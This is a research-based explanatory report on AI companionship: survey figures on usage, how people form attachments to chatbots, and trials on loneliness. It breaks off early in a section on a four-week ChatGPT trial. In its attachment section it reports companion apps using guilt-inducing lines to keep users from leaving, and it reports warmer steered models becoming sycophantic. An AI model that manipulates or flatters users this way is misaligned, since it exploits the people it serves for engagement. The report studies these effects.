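# AI companionship and slow change in human relationships and identity

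## What is AI companionship, and how common is it?

AI companionship is the use of conversational AI for company, emotional support or romance. For example, someone might tell a chatbot about a bad day, keep up a flirtation with an invented character, ask how to patch up a quarrel with a sister, or chat because nobody else is awake. Any software counts as an AI companion when someone uses it in these ways.

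Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell a relationship with a character that has a name and a personality. Most people use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for writing, coding and looking things up, but these chatbots will also talk about personal matters such as a divorce, and most AI companionship seems to happen there. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that among British adults who had turned to AI for company or support, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a product designed for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a poll of a thousand American adults who use AI for social or emotional purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, and only 1% used Character.AI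 more than any other chatbot.

AI companionship therefore has to be defined by use rather than by product, since one person can ask the same chatbot for a recipe and then for comfort. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studies this mixture of assistant and companion. A definition based on use has an unclear boundary. A man who asks ChatGPT whether to take a job in another city wants information, but he may also want somebody to think aloud with, and he may not know how much he wants of each. Pollsters have to decide whether to count him as using AI for companionship, and they disagree.

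People formed one-sided bonds well before chatbots. In 1956 the social scientists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described the intimacy that audiences felt with television hosts who did not know them, and called it "para-social". In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's own sentences back into questions. Weizenbaum was dismayed by how readily people confided in it. Replika, which opened to the public in 2017, grew out of a chatbot that its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had made from the messages of a dead friend. Character.AI followed in 2022 with characters that users could write themselves. ChatGPT arrived a few months later and brought fluent conversation to many people who would never have installed a companion app. Researchers still call bonds with chatbots parasocial, meaning that one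 side feels a bond the other cannot return in the ordinary way, although the term fits chatbots less well than television hosts because chatbots reply to the user.

### What "slow change" means

Suppose a woman starts regularly talking about her working day with a chatbot in the evening. She may feel calmer, or begin to describe herself in phrases she picked up there. Those are effects on the user. Her husband now hears less about her day, so the habit also changes their relationship and affects someone who didn't choose it. If enough couples change in the same way, people may stop expecting a partner to listen to such things, and a husband who wants to hear about his wife's work may start to seem a little needy. That would be a change in a shared norm, and it would also affect couples who have never used a chatbot.

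The example is invented, and any step in it could fail or have the opposite effect. She might be better company at dinner because she has already aired the day's irritations. But the example shows why the three levels need separate evidence. A study in which users report feeling fine leaves out the husband, and a study of one couple at a time would miss the norm, which consists of what people in general expect of one another.

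Slow change here means a gradual shift at any of these levels, over months or years, in steps too small for anyone to report. A sudden incident, such as a suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot or a delusion that a chatbot has reinforced, has a date, a victim and usually a transcript, so a court or regulator has something to examine. The woman's evening habit leaves no such record. Slow change isn't necessarily bad, but when it is, the harm is diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many people and has no single culprit.

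AI companionship is too recent for researchers to know how ten years of it affects a marriage. Of the Americans Rainie and Husser polled in May 2026, 34% had been interacting with AI of any sort for less than a year, and another 48% for one to two years.

### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

The main obstacle to measuring the effects of AI companionship is the selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before the use began but can be mistaken for its result. Some surveys find that companion users are lonelier than other people, but the AI may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Companion users also differ in less obvious ways. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy users of AI in general were eleven times more likely than others to have sought companionship from it, so comparing companion users with non-users largely means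 comparing heavy AI users with people who rarely use AI.

A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to groups. With enough participants, the groups start out alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured traits, so later differences between them come from the treatment or from luck, whose effect statistical tests can bound. Kirk and colleagues ran such a trial with 2,028 British adults. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the same AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to befriend. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

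Everyone in that trial talked to a chatbot, so it can show how a warmer chatbot affects people compared with a colder one. To estimate the effect of a month's use itself, the researchers compared their participants with a second group of 1,506 people who had a single conversation. Both groups came from the same pool, but people were not randomly assigned to one or the other, and Kirk and colleagues do not treat the comparison as evidence of cause and effect. The trial also covered only four weeks of conversation, and researchers could hardly assign people to ten years of it.

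Changes over longer periods call for longitudinal studies, which measure the same people more than once. These studies can show which came first, such as whether people who were lonely in January use a companion more by June, or people who used one in January are lonelier by June. But they cannot rule out that something else, such as a bereavement, caused both. A trial can also be longitudinal, as the British one was, with daily, weekly and monthly measurements.

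Whatever their design, studies usually report results as an effect size, a difference expressed in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation measures how widely people ordinarily differ on a scale. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 SD small. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the average person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile, a change no friend would notice. In the British trial, people randomly assigned to talk about emotional matters ended the month 0.06 SD lower on emotional health than people assigned to talk about politics, which would put the average member of the first group at about the 48th percentile of the second.

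A small shift in a population's average can matter because of how it changes the number of people at the extremes. If 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the average on a scale of distress, raising everyone's score by 0.2 SD would put 3.6% above that mark. That is over half as many again, though hardly anyone would have changed by an amount they could feel. This example only illustrates the arithmetic and is not evidence that AI companionship shifts anything by 0.2 SD.

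### How many people do it

Published figures for the share of people who use AI companions range from about 4% to above 70%. Some of that range reflects real differences between age groups and countries, but most of it comes from how pollsters define AI companionship and how often someone must engage in it to be counted.

In the British survey, the estimate depends on how often someone must use AI for companionship to be counted. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. In the past year, 33% had done so, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The same answers could therefore be reported as one British adult in three or one in twenty-five. The sample matched the census on characteristics such as age, but participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot for a month as part of a study, so they may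 well be keener on chatbots than other British adults. If so, all three figures are somewhat high.

Which figure matters depends on whether the change is in individual users or in social norms. If an effect on a user's mood or habits builds with repetition, it should appear first among the 4%. For norms, the 33% may be the better guide, since people can come to see something as ordinary after trying it twice.

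A survey by Rainie and Husser, who direct the two polling units at Elon University in North Carolina, classified 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". The polling firm YouGov screened 4,031 online adults and showed a list of activities to those who used AI chatbots at least occasionally. Respondents counted as companion users if they had used AI in the past six months for any one of seven activities on the list, including to amuse or entertain themselves.

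| Purpose in the past six months | Share of "companion users" | Rough share of all online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement or entertainment | 66% | 18% |
| Advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Discussing feelings | 32% | 9% |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | 29% | 8% |
| Companionship when lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Roleplaying situations they might face | 17% | 5% |
| Romantic chat | 9% | 2% |

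The middle column comes from Rainie and Husser, and the last is that column multiplied by 27%. The 27% includes anyone who used AI for amusement, even someone who asked Copilot for a limerick in March. It is hard to tell how many people qualified through amusement alone, because they could tick several purposes. But at least 38% of the group ticked something other than amusement, so a definition without it would give a figure between 10% and 27% of online adults. A definition that required loneliness would give about 5%, and one that required romance about 2%. In the press release announcing the poll, Elon University (2026) described all 27% as having "significant emotional or social interactions" with AI, which is more than the screening question can support.

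Even within that group, answers depended on how the question was worded. Asked to choose among three descriptions of their relationship with AI, 45% chose "just a tool", 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% chose something like a friend or confidant. But when the pollsters asked the same people directly whether they considered their AI a friend, 31% said yes, nearly twice as many, and another 15% said it was more complicated than that, according to the poll's illustrated report, Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). Many people probably have no settled view of what the chatbot is to them and pick the closest answer available.

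Definitions do not fully explain the differences between surveys, though. The British question excluded amusement and was asked earlier, yet it produced a higher figure than the American one (33% against 27%). Its longer window, a year instead of six months, would account for part of the gap. Another part may arise because people who volunteer for chatbot experiments are keener on chatbots than most. "Social interaction" is also a loose phrase that could include saying good morning to ChatGPT. The gap is therefore weak evidence that British people are lonelier or more willing to socialise with chatbots.

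### Teenagers and young adults

The largest recent survey of young people comes from the polling company Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. According to *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the results, Gallup surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Its opening paragraph describes the last group as young people who "had an AI companion", which is a stronger claim, because someone can use AI as a companion without having an ongoing relationship with it.

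In the same survey, 93% reported at least one strong friendship conducted in person. Even if the remaining 7% all used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the 33% who did. So at least about four in five of these young companion users have a strong in-person friendship. We can't tell from these figures whether they see their friends less than they otherwise would.

Gallup found that twice as many young people had sought advice from AI as had sought company, so it matters whether other polls separate the two. OnSide's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025), an English youth charity's survey of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18, found that 39% had turned to chatbots for "advice, company or support". An unknown share of that 39% wanted practical advice, such as what to revise or how to treat spots. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), from Crossmap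 News, reports on a survey of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. More than a third said they have an AI companion, and most of those found the software easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives. The three surveys counted different things, so their similar figures, all between a third and two fifths, don't show that they agree.

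The highest commonly cited figure is for American teenagers. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of companionship use "as high as 70%" in that group. The best-known figure of that size comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents on children's media, which found that 72% of 13-to-17-year-olds had used an AI companion at least once. A single use is a low bar, and fewer teenagers were regular users, with 52% using one at least a few times a month and 13% daily. Daily users made up about 18% of the teenagers who had ever used a companion. Among British adults, 33% had used one in the past year and 4% used one daily, or about 12% of past-year users. American teenagers who try a companion may therefore be more likely to keep using it, but the two surveys defined their subject too differently to support a firm comparison.

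Estimates also depend on who is surveyed. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France in late 2025, and included only those who had already used a chatbot. In the American sample, 30% of these chatbot users, rather than of all teenagers, used chatbots "frequently" to socialise. "Frequently" meant that they had answered "often" or "almost always". Neither answer corresponds to a number of days, so the figure cannot be compared with a weekly or daily rate.

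### Differences by age and country

AI companionship is less common among older adults. In the United States, the drop comes at around fifty. Rainie and Husser classed 36% of online Americans aged 18 to 29 as companion users and 38% of those aged 30 to 49, but only 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those over 65. In Britain, Kirk and colleagues estimated that the odds of having used AI for company fall by 2% with each additional year of age, so a person's odds are a little over half those of someone thirty years younger.

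A narrower definition would widen the American age gap. Among people who counted as users, those aged 45 and over were more likely than younger people to have used AI for amusement (72% against 64%) and much less likely to have used it because they felt lonely (13% against 24%). Multiplying the loneliness shares by each age group's overall rate of use suggests that about 9% of online adults under 45 have used AI for company when lonely, against perhaps 2% of those over 45. These estimates are rough because the two sets of figures use slightly different age bands, but the gap, at about four to one, is large enough to remain even if they are quite inaccurate.

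Men were somewhat more likely than women to count as companion users (30% versus 24%). In Bickham and colleagues' survey of American boys and girls, 46% of the boys saw chatbots as a potential friend, compared with 33% of the girls.

Rates of AI companionship differ widely between countries. Among teenage chatbot users, 30% in the United States often used chatbots to socialise, compared with 34% in Brazil and only 13% in France. Gallup's figures on AI use of every kind also put Brazil ahead of the United States, with almost 40% of young Brazilians using AI daily, compared with about 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Bickham and colleagues found that 36% of American teenagers used chatbots daily, but they surveyed only teenagers who had used one before. People who use chatbots more often seem more likely to use them for companionship. In the American adult poll,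 two thirds of daily chatbot users qualified as companion users, compared with under a third of those who used chatbots a few times a year. If that holds elsewhere, countries that take up AI for schoolwork and office work will probably also see a good deal of AI companionship, even if nobody started using AI for that purpose.

How highly people rate AI companionship varies more between countries than how many people use it. Gault reports that almost half of the young Australians who used AI as a companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of their Polish counterparts. In most countries, the most common rating was medium. Gallup's researchers warn against comparing these ratings with ratings of human friends, because young people may expect less of a chatbot, or something different. Those expectations may also be changing. Bickham and colleagues note that fewer American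 teenagers describe chatbots as "creepy" than two years earlier.

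## How do people become attached to a chatbot?

People seem to bond with a chatbot in much the same way as they do with a new acquaintance. The replies sound human, so users answer as they would answer a person. They mention something personal, the response makes them feel understood, and they come back to say more, until talking to the chatbot is a normal part of their day. Researchers have some evidence for each of these steps, but less evidence that each one leads to the next.

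### From a friendly reply to a habit

People can respond socially to a machine without believing that it has feelings. In experiments from the 1990s, people were polite to desktop computers even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Chatbots give much stronger social cues, and small changes in their wording affect how close people feel to them. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15 two short conversations in which a chatbot comforted a pupil after classmates ignored the pupil's ideas. Both chatbots gave similar advice, but one promised "I've got your back no matter what happens", while the other mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings. On a five-point scale of emotional closeness, the adolescents rated the affectionate chatbot 3.62 and the plainer one 2.83.

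The adolescents had only read two transcripts of somebody else's conversations, each under 200 words, so their preferences are first impressions. But those who preferred the affectionate style had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the plain style or liked both. The affectionate style may appeal most to people who already lack company.

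The next step is telling the chatbot something personal. Psychologists have long held that people grow closer by gradually confiding more in each other, and a chatbot makes confiding easy because it won't gossip or look bored. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how comfortable they felt sharing personal information with the AI. The average was 68 out of 100, even with people who talked to a deliberately cold version included. Other measures of attachment averaged between 42 and 50, which suggests that people will confide in a chatbot well before they feel much for it.

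People can come to use a chatbot regularly by turning to it in spare moments. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes interviews with 14 Replika users. Some talked to the app at lunch or before bed, or kept it open while they worked.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 American users of Replika and Character.AI to test whether these steps go together. People who credited their companion with more agency, meaning a capacity to think, remember and plan, reported a stronger parasocial bond with it. Those with a stronger bond engaged with it more, and those who engaged more were more attached. But participants answered all the questions in one sitting, so the order of the steps comes from theory. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, bond and engagement, about half of the statistical paths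 were no longer significant.

Hwang and colleagues then asked 110 of these people to talk to a new chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, once a week for four weeks. It had no character beyond a brief instruction to act as a companion and listen. Participants rated it on the same 22 scales they had used for their own companion. In the first week, many of the ratings were already close to those for their own companion, probably because people brought their expectations with them. The gap widened on 16 of the scales in the second week and began to narrow from the third. On a seven-point scale of attachment, people's own companions scored higher by 0.30 points in the first week, 0.79 in the second, 0.37 in the third and 0.24 in the fourth.

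From these curves, Hwang and colleagues project that most ratings would match after five to eight sessions. That projection is generous, because many of the gaps were about as wide in the fourth week as in the first, so much of the narrowing was a recovery from a poor second week. By then 26 people had dropped out, and if they were the ones who disliked the new chatbot, the average may have improved without anyone changing their mind. The gap narrowed most clearly in how intimate people's disclosures were, from 0.96 to 0.54. On withdrawal, which measured how restless people would feel if they lost access, the gap stayed at around 0.65. People who already have an AI companion can evidently learn to confide in a plain chatbot within a month, but they would still be more upset to lose their companion.

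### Liking and wanting

Someone who keeps returning to a chatbot may not be enjoying it. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two usually go together, but one can occur without the other. A person may keep opening a phone game that stopped being fun weeks ago, and in severe addictions people crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure.

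Kirk and colleagues designed their trial to measure liking and wanting separately while varying how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They varied this by altering the model's internal calculations, because a participant might have undone a simple instruction to be friendly or formal by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. A language model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one to find a "steering vector", a pattern of numbers that made warm replies more likely when added to the model's own.

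A setting of +1 added the whole pattern, and −1 subtracted it. Settings of +0.5 and −0.5 added or subtracted half of it, and 0 left the model as its developer, Meta, had released it. When users in simulated conversations asked for a different manner, the steered model barely changed, while models relying on written instructions moved by about four points on a ten-point scale.

At the positive settings, the model's "warmth" included joking, expressing emotions, talking about experiences it claimed to have had, and expressing interest in its relationship with the user. The model also became more sycophantic, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of warmth from the effect of being agreed with.

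The researchers gave each of the 2,028 participants one of the five settings. They also randomly chose whether each person would discuss their own emotional life or debate British policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations. The 1,506 people in the single-conversation group answered further questions about a month later. About nine in ten of those who began the month of conversations finished it. Memory made little difference to most results, perhaps because a warm model seemed to remember people even when it had no memory. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them.

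### What a month of warmth did

The table compares people who had either of the two warmer versions with people who had either of the two colder ones.

| Measure (0 to 100) | Warmer minus colder | Pattern over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmth |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmth |
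| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared before and after |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Settled within a week |
| Impression that AI is conscious | +11.0 | One measurement, at the end |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 | One measurement, at the end |

The appeal of warmth shrank quickly. About half of the change came from participants liking the warmer versions less over time, and about half from their liking the colder versions more. Warmth made the chatbot more pleasant, but participants found the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful throughout.

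More warmth did not always make people more attached. The +0.5 version scored highest on engagement, attachment, friendship and the wish for future companionship, ahead of the warmer +1 version on all four. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood may put off someone who would have welcomed some friendliness.

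Wanting followed a different course from liking. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It rose by about two points a week on average, with most of the rise in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Participants with warmer versions scored six points higher. Ordinary sadness at an ending might explain the late rise, but it cannot explain this difference, since everyone's conversations were ending.

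People felt less understood as the weeks went by. Kirk and colleagues contrast this with long human relationships, in which early excitement fades but attachment deepens and continues to do people good.

The researchers also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-reported feelings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Still, 44% did so, and their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. Those who said goodbye also reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 against 36). But the warmer versions did not get more goodbyes overall than the colder ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one, some probably just out of politeness.

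The 5.8-point increase in people's wish for future AI companionship matters most for slow change, because it concerns what they might do after the study. Discussing emotional topics rather than policy raised this wish by 7.5 points. Among people who had only one conversation, neither warmth nor topic had a clear effect a month later. A few weeks with a friendly chatbot may therefore increase demand for friendly chatbots, although the trial measured people's intentions and not their later use.

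The warmer versions also changed how people saw AI. Most participants still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend and doubted that AI is conscious, but those with warmer versions moved noticeably towards seeing it as a friend and thinking AI is conscious. The consciousness questions were about AI assistants in general, so people had applied their impression of one chatbot to others. A single conversation did not change how strongly people believed that AI really is conscious.

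### Did it do them any good?

Warmth had no detectable effect on people's psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and wellbeing into an emotional health score and a social health score. On emotional health, the warmer and colder groups differed by 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05 SD either way. On social health, the difference was 0.04 SD in favour of the warmer versions, which is small enough to be due to chance. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version, but this effect also faded over the month.

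People who discussed emotional matters had slightly lower emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 SD). Compared with people who had only one conversation, the policy group had improved by 0.09 SD, while the emotional group was about the same. This comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that talking through their troubles with a chatbot left people no worse off, and that they would have gained a little more from debating policy.

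Averages could hide a minority who were doing badly, so the researchers also drew two trend lines for each participant, one for liking the AI and one for wanting it. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%, while 14% came to like the AI more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a signal of dependency. That 23% is a share of everyone in the month-long study, including people who had the coldest version of the AI.

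To show how much of this was due to warmth, Kirk and colleagues calculated a "number needed to harm", an epidemiological measure of how many people must face a risk before one more of them suffers the outcome. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the two groups. The number was 23 for warmer versions compared with colder ones, so the pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with warmth. It was also 23 for emotional topics compared with political ones. The number was 11 for people who had a warm version and emotional topics compared with those who had a cold version and political topics, a difference of about 9 percentage points.

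"Harm" is a strong word for two trends that point in different directions, especially when one depends so much on how people felt in the final week. The 23% of participants who came to want the AI more but like it less is also a smaller share than chance would predict. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual share was lower because people who came to want the AI more usually came to like it more as well. The differences between randomised groups are better evidence that warmth and emotional topics add some risk, though the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier for an expected result to count as significant.

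### Why training may favour warmth

Developers usually refine a language model by collecting people's preferences between its replies and adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. Most of these judgements concern a single interaction, and warmth is most appealing at first. In the British trial, warmth's advantage was 11 points in the first session, nearly three times what it was by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues suggest that relying on such judgements is partly why chatbots have become so sociable. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes the same link.

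Models became warmer between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released in that period and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as warm as the trial's model would have been at a setting of +0.28. That is more than halfway from the unaltered model to the +0.5 version, which produced the most attachment.

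This trend fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since companies may also have made their models friendlier on purpose. If short-term ratings are the cause, warmth should eventually stop rising, because participants liked the +1 version less than the +0.5 version. It would tend to settle near the level at which people become most attached, even if no company intended that.

### Is it attachment in the psychologist's sense?

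In psychology, "attachment" has a narrower meaning than fondness. Attachment theory began with infants and their carers, and describes a bond with four markers. An attached person tries to stay close to someone, suffers when separated from them, turns to them for comfort when distressed (a "safe haven"), and draws enough security from them to go out and try things (a "secure base").

De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a close family member, while ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine features that other objects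 of attachment have only in part. For example, a celebrity can't reply, a pet can't express sympathy in words, and a friend is sometimes asleep or irritable.

De Freitas adds that people can become attached to a chatbot that seems to need them, because they are motivated to look after it. An audit of five companion apps found that all of them used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, such as the line "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user may then stay to spare the chatbot's feelings, even if they no longer want comfort that evening. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work best on people who are already attached, which an experiment could test.

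Other psychologists are not convinced that people's bonds with chatbots are attachment in the strict sense. Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. They concluded that the bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not show attachment (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

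The disagreement is largely about how much evidence is needed to call a bond an attachment. De Freitas's evidence for the four markers comes mostly from different studies of different people, so it shows that each marker occurs but not that one person's bond with a chatbot has all four. De Freitas also concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest. That marker matters a good deal for how relationships change over time, because a companion that gives people the confidence to meet others would have very different effects from one that only comforts them.

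### Is it addiction?

Researchers who describe heavy chatbot use as an addiction usually look for signs also seen in gambling or gaming addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, they need more of it to get the same effect, and they feel bad when they stop. There is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use.

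The comparison with addiction partly fits. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* lists features that chatbots share with established behavioural addictions, including constant availability and quick, personalised feedback. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that many users who tried to quit found willpower was not enough, although hobbies such as drawing or writing fan fiction helped those who had been absorbed in roleplay. In the British trial, wanting grew on average while the appeal of warmth faded, a pattern Gausen describes as addiction-like.

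When Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app in 2023, users reacted with grief and anger. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a clinical review, likens these reactions to withdrawal, while De Freitas treats them as separation distress, a sign of attachment. The reactions alone can't show which interpretation is right, because people get upset both when they lose a friend and when they quit smoking.

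Some results of the British trial also don't look like addiction. A larger dose of an addictive substance generally strengthens dependence, but the warmest chatbot put people off. The warmer versions didn't measurably damage people's health. Kirk and colleagues think the risk may be better described as displacement, meaning that a person spends time on a chatbot that does them little good and has less time for sleep, exercise or friends.

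Addiction, strictly defined, also requires that someone loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out other parts of life, or continues despite the harm it does. The trial could hardly have detected any of these. The researchers decided when people talked to the chatbot, kept each conversation to a few minutes and paid them to take part, so people had little chance to overuse it or lose interest and stop. The trial measured how people felt about returning to the chatbot, but not whether they would have formed a habit on their own.

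The trial's participants were adults from the general population, so the results may not apply to teenagers or to people who sought out a companion because they were lonely. The researchers needed access to the chatbot's internal calculations, so they used a single open model, Llama 3.1, which was much smaller than the leading systems even at the time. A more capable model might stay interesting for longer, and liking would then fade more slowly than it did here. It might also be better at making people feel understood, but we can't know from this trial whether that would make the attachment healthier or just stronger.

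## Do AI companions ease loneliness or deepen it?

Talking to an AI companion usually makes people feel less lonely for a while. In trials that last several weeks, the benefit mostly disappears. Some studies of longer use link AI companionship with greater loneliness, but they provide much weaker evidence than the trials about whether one causes the other.

Psychologists define loneliness as a painful gap between the company people have and the company they want. Researchers can ask people whether they feel left out right now, which may change within minutes, or how often they feel that nobody really knows them, which changes more slowly. The short experiments mostly measure momentary loneliness, while the longer studies tend to measure general loneliness. This difference explains some of their apparent disagreement.

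### The first fifteen minutes

The clearest evidence that AI companions ease loneliness comes from De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In one experiment, they paid online workers to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. One group texted Jessie, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and was instructed to be creative and very talkative. A second group also texted Jessie but were told that Jessie was a person. The other three groups texted another worker, watched YouTube, or sat alone with their thoughts. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

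| How people spent the 15 minutes | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texting an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| Texting another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| Texting a chatbot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

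The chatbot and the human stranger relieved loneliness by almost the same amount, about a quarter of a standard deviation. This effect was small but larger than the change after watching YouTube, which could have been due to chance. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the chatbot and the stranger. The stranger was also another paid worker, and a friend might have helped more.

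The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, nearly all for failing a comprehension question that seems to have been confusing. The results held when those people were included. The researchers also excluded the 63% of the fifth group who realised that Jessie was a chatbot. The 32 who remained were no longer a random sample, so we can't conclude much from their larger improvement.

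To find out why the companion helped, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. One was a caring companion. Another was a general assistant instructed to be formal and avoid personal interaction. The third would only convert units, do simple arithmetic and correct grammar. After 15 minutes, loneliness had fallen by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and had hardly changed with the third chatbot. The companion's advantage was 0.38 standard deviations over the assistant and 0.50 over the third chatbot.

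The researchers attribute most of this advantage to "feeling heard", the sense that someone has understood your thoughts and feelings and received them with attention, empathy and respect. They measured it with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". On a 100-point scale, people rated the companion 71 for making them feel heard, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In a statistical model that also included how competent the chatbot seemed, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as competence did. But people gave all these ratings in one sitting after the conversation, so those the chat had cheered up may have rated everything more generously.

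People who are asked about loneliness beforehand may also guess what the experiment is about, so De Freitas and colleagues ran a version with 713 people in which they asked only afterwards. People who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 for loneliness, against 36.9 for those who had used the limited chatbot, a difference of 0.40 SD. The comparison slightly favors the companion, because the limited chatbot refused most attempts at conversation. But that chatbot had not made people lonelier in the earlier experiment, so irritation with it probably explains little of the gap.

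### A week of conversations

De Freitas and colleagues also tested whether the relief wears off with repetition. For seven days, 314 people talked to an improved version of the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while 362 others only filled in a short loneliness questionnaire. Every day, the chatbot users felt less lonely after their conversation than before it, by an average of 5.9 points (0.20 SD). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. Their scores after talking were also significantly lower than the comparison group's on four of the seven days.

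However, the relief does not seem to have lasted until the next conversation. Chatbot users were about as lonely before their daily sessions with Jessie as people who had no chatbot. Their loneliness before a session averaged 36.6 over the week, while the comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, and at least as fast in the comparison group, perhaps because being asked every day how they felt seemed caring in itself.

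More people dropped out of the chatbot group than the comparison group (23% against 14%), probably because using the chatbot took more time. If the people who disliked Jessie left, the remaining users would be more satisfied than the original group. But the researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts and when they matched the two groups on demographic traits, so the uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the daily relief from loneliness.

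### Several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran with 981 adults. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked), which made nine groups. Participants rated their loneliness on an eight-question scale from 1 to 4 and averaged 2.2 at the start.

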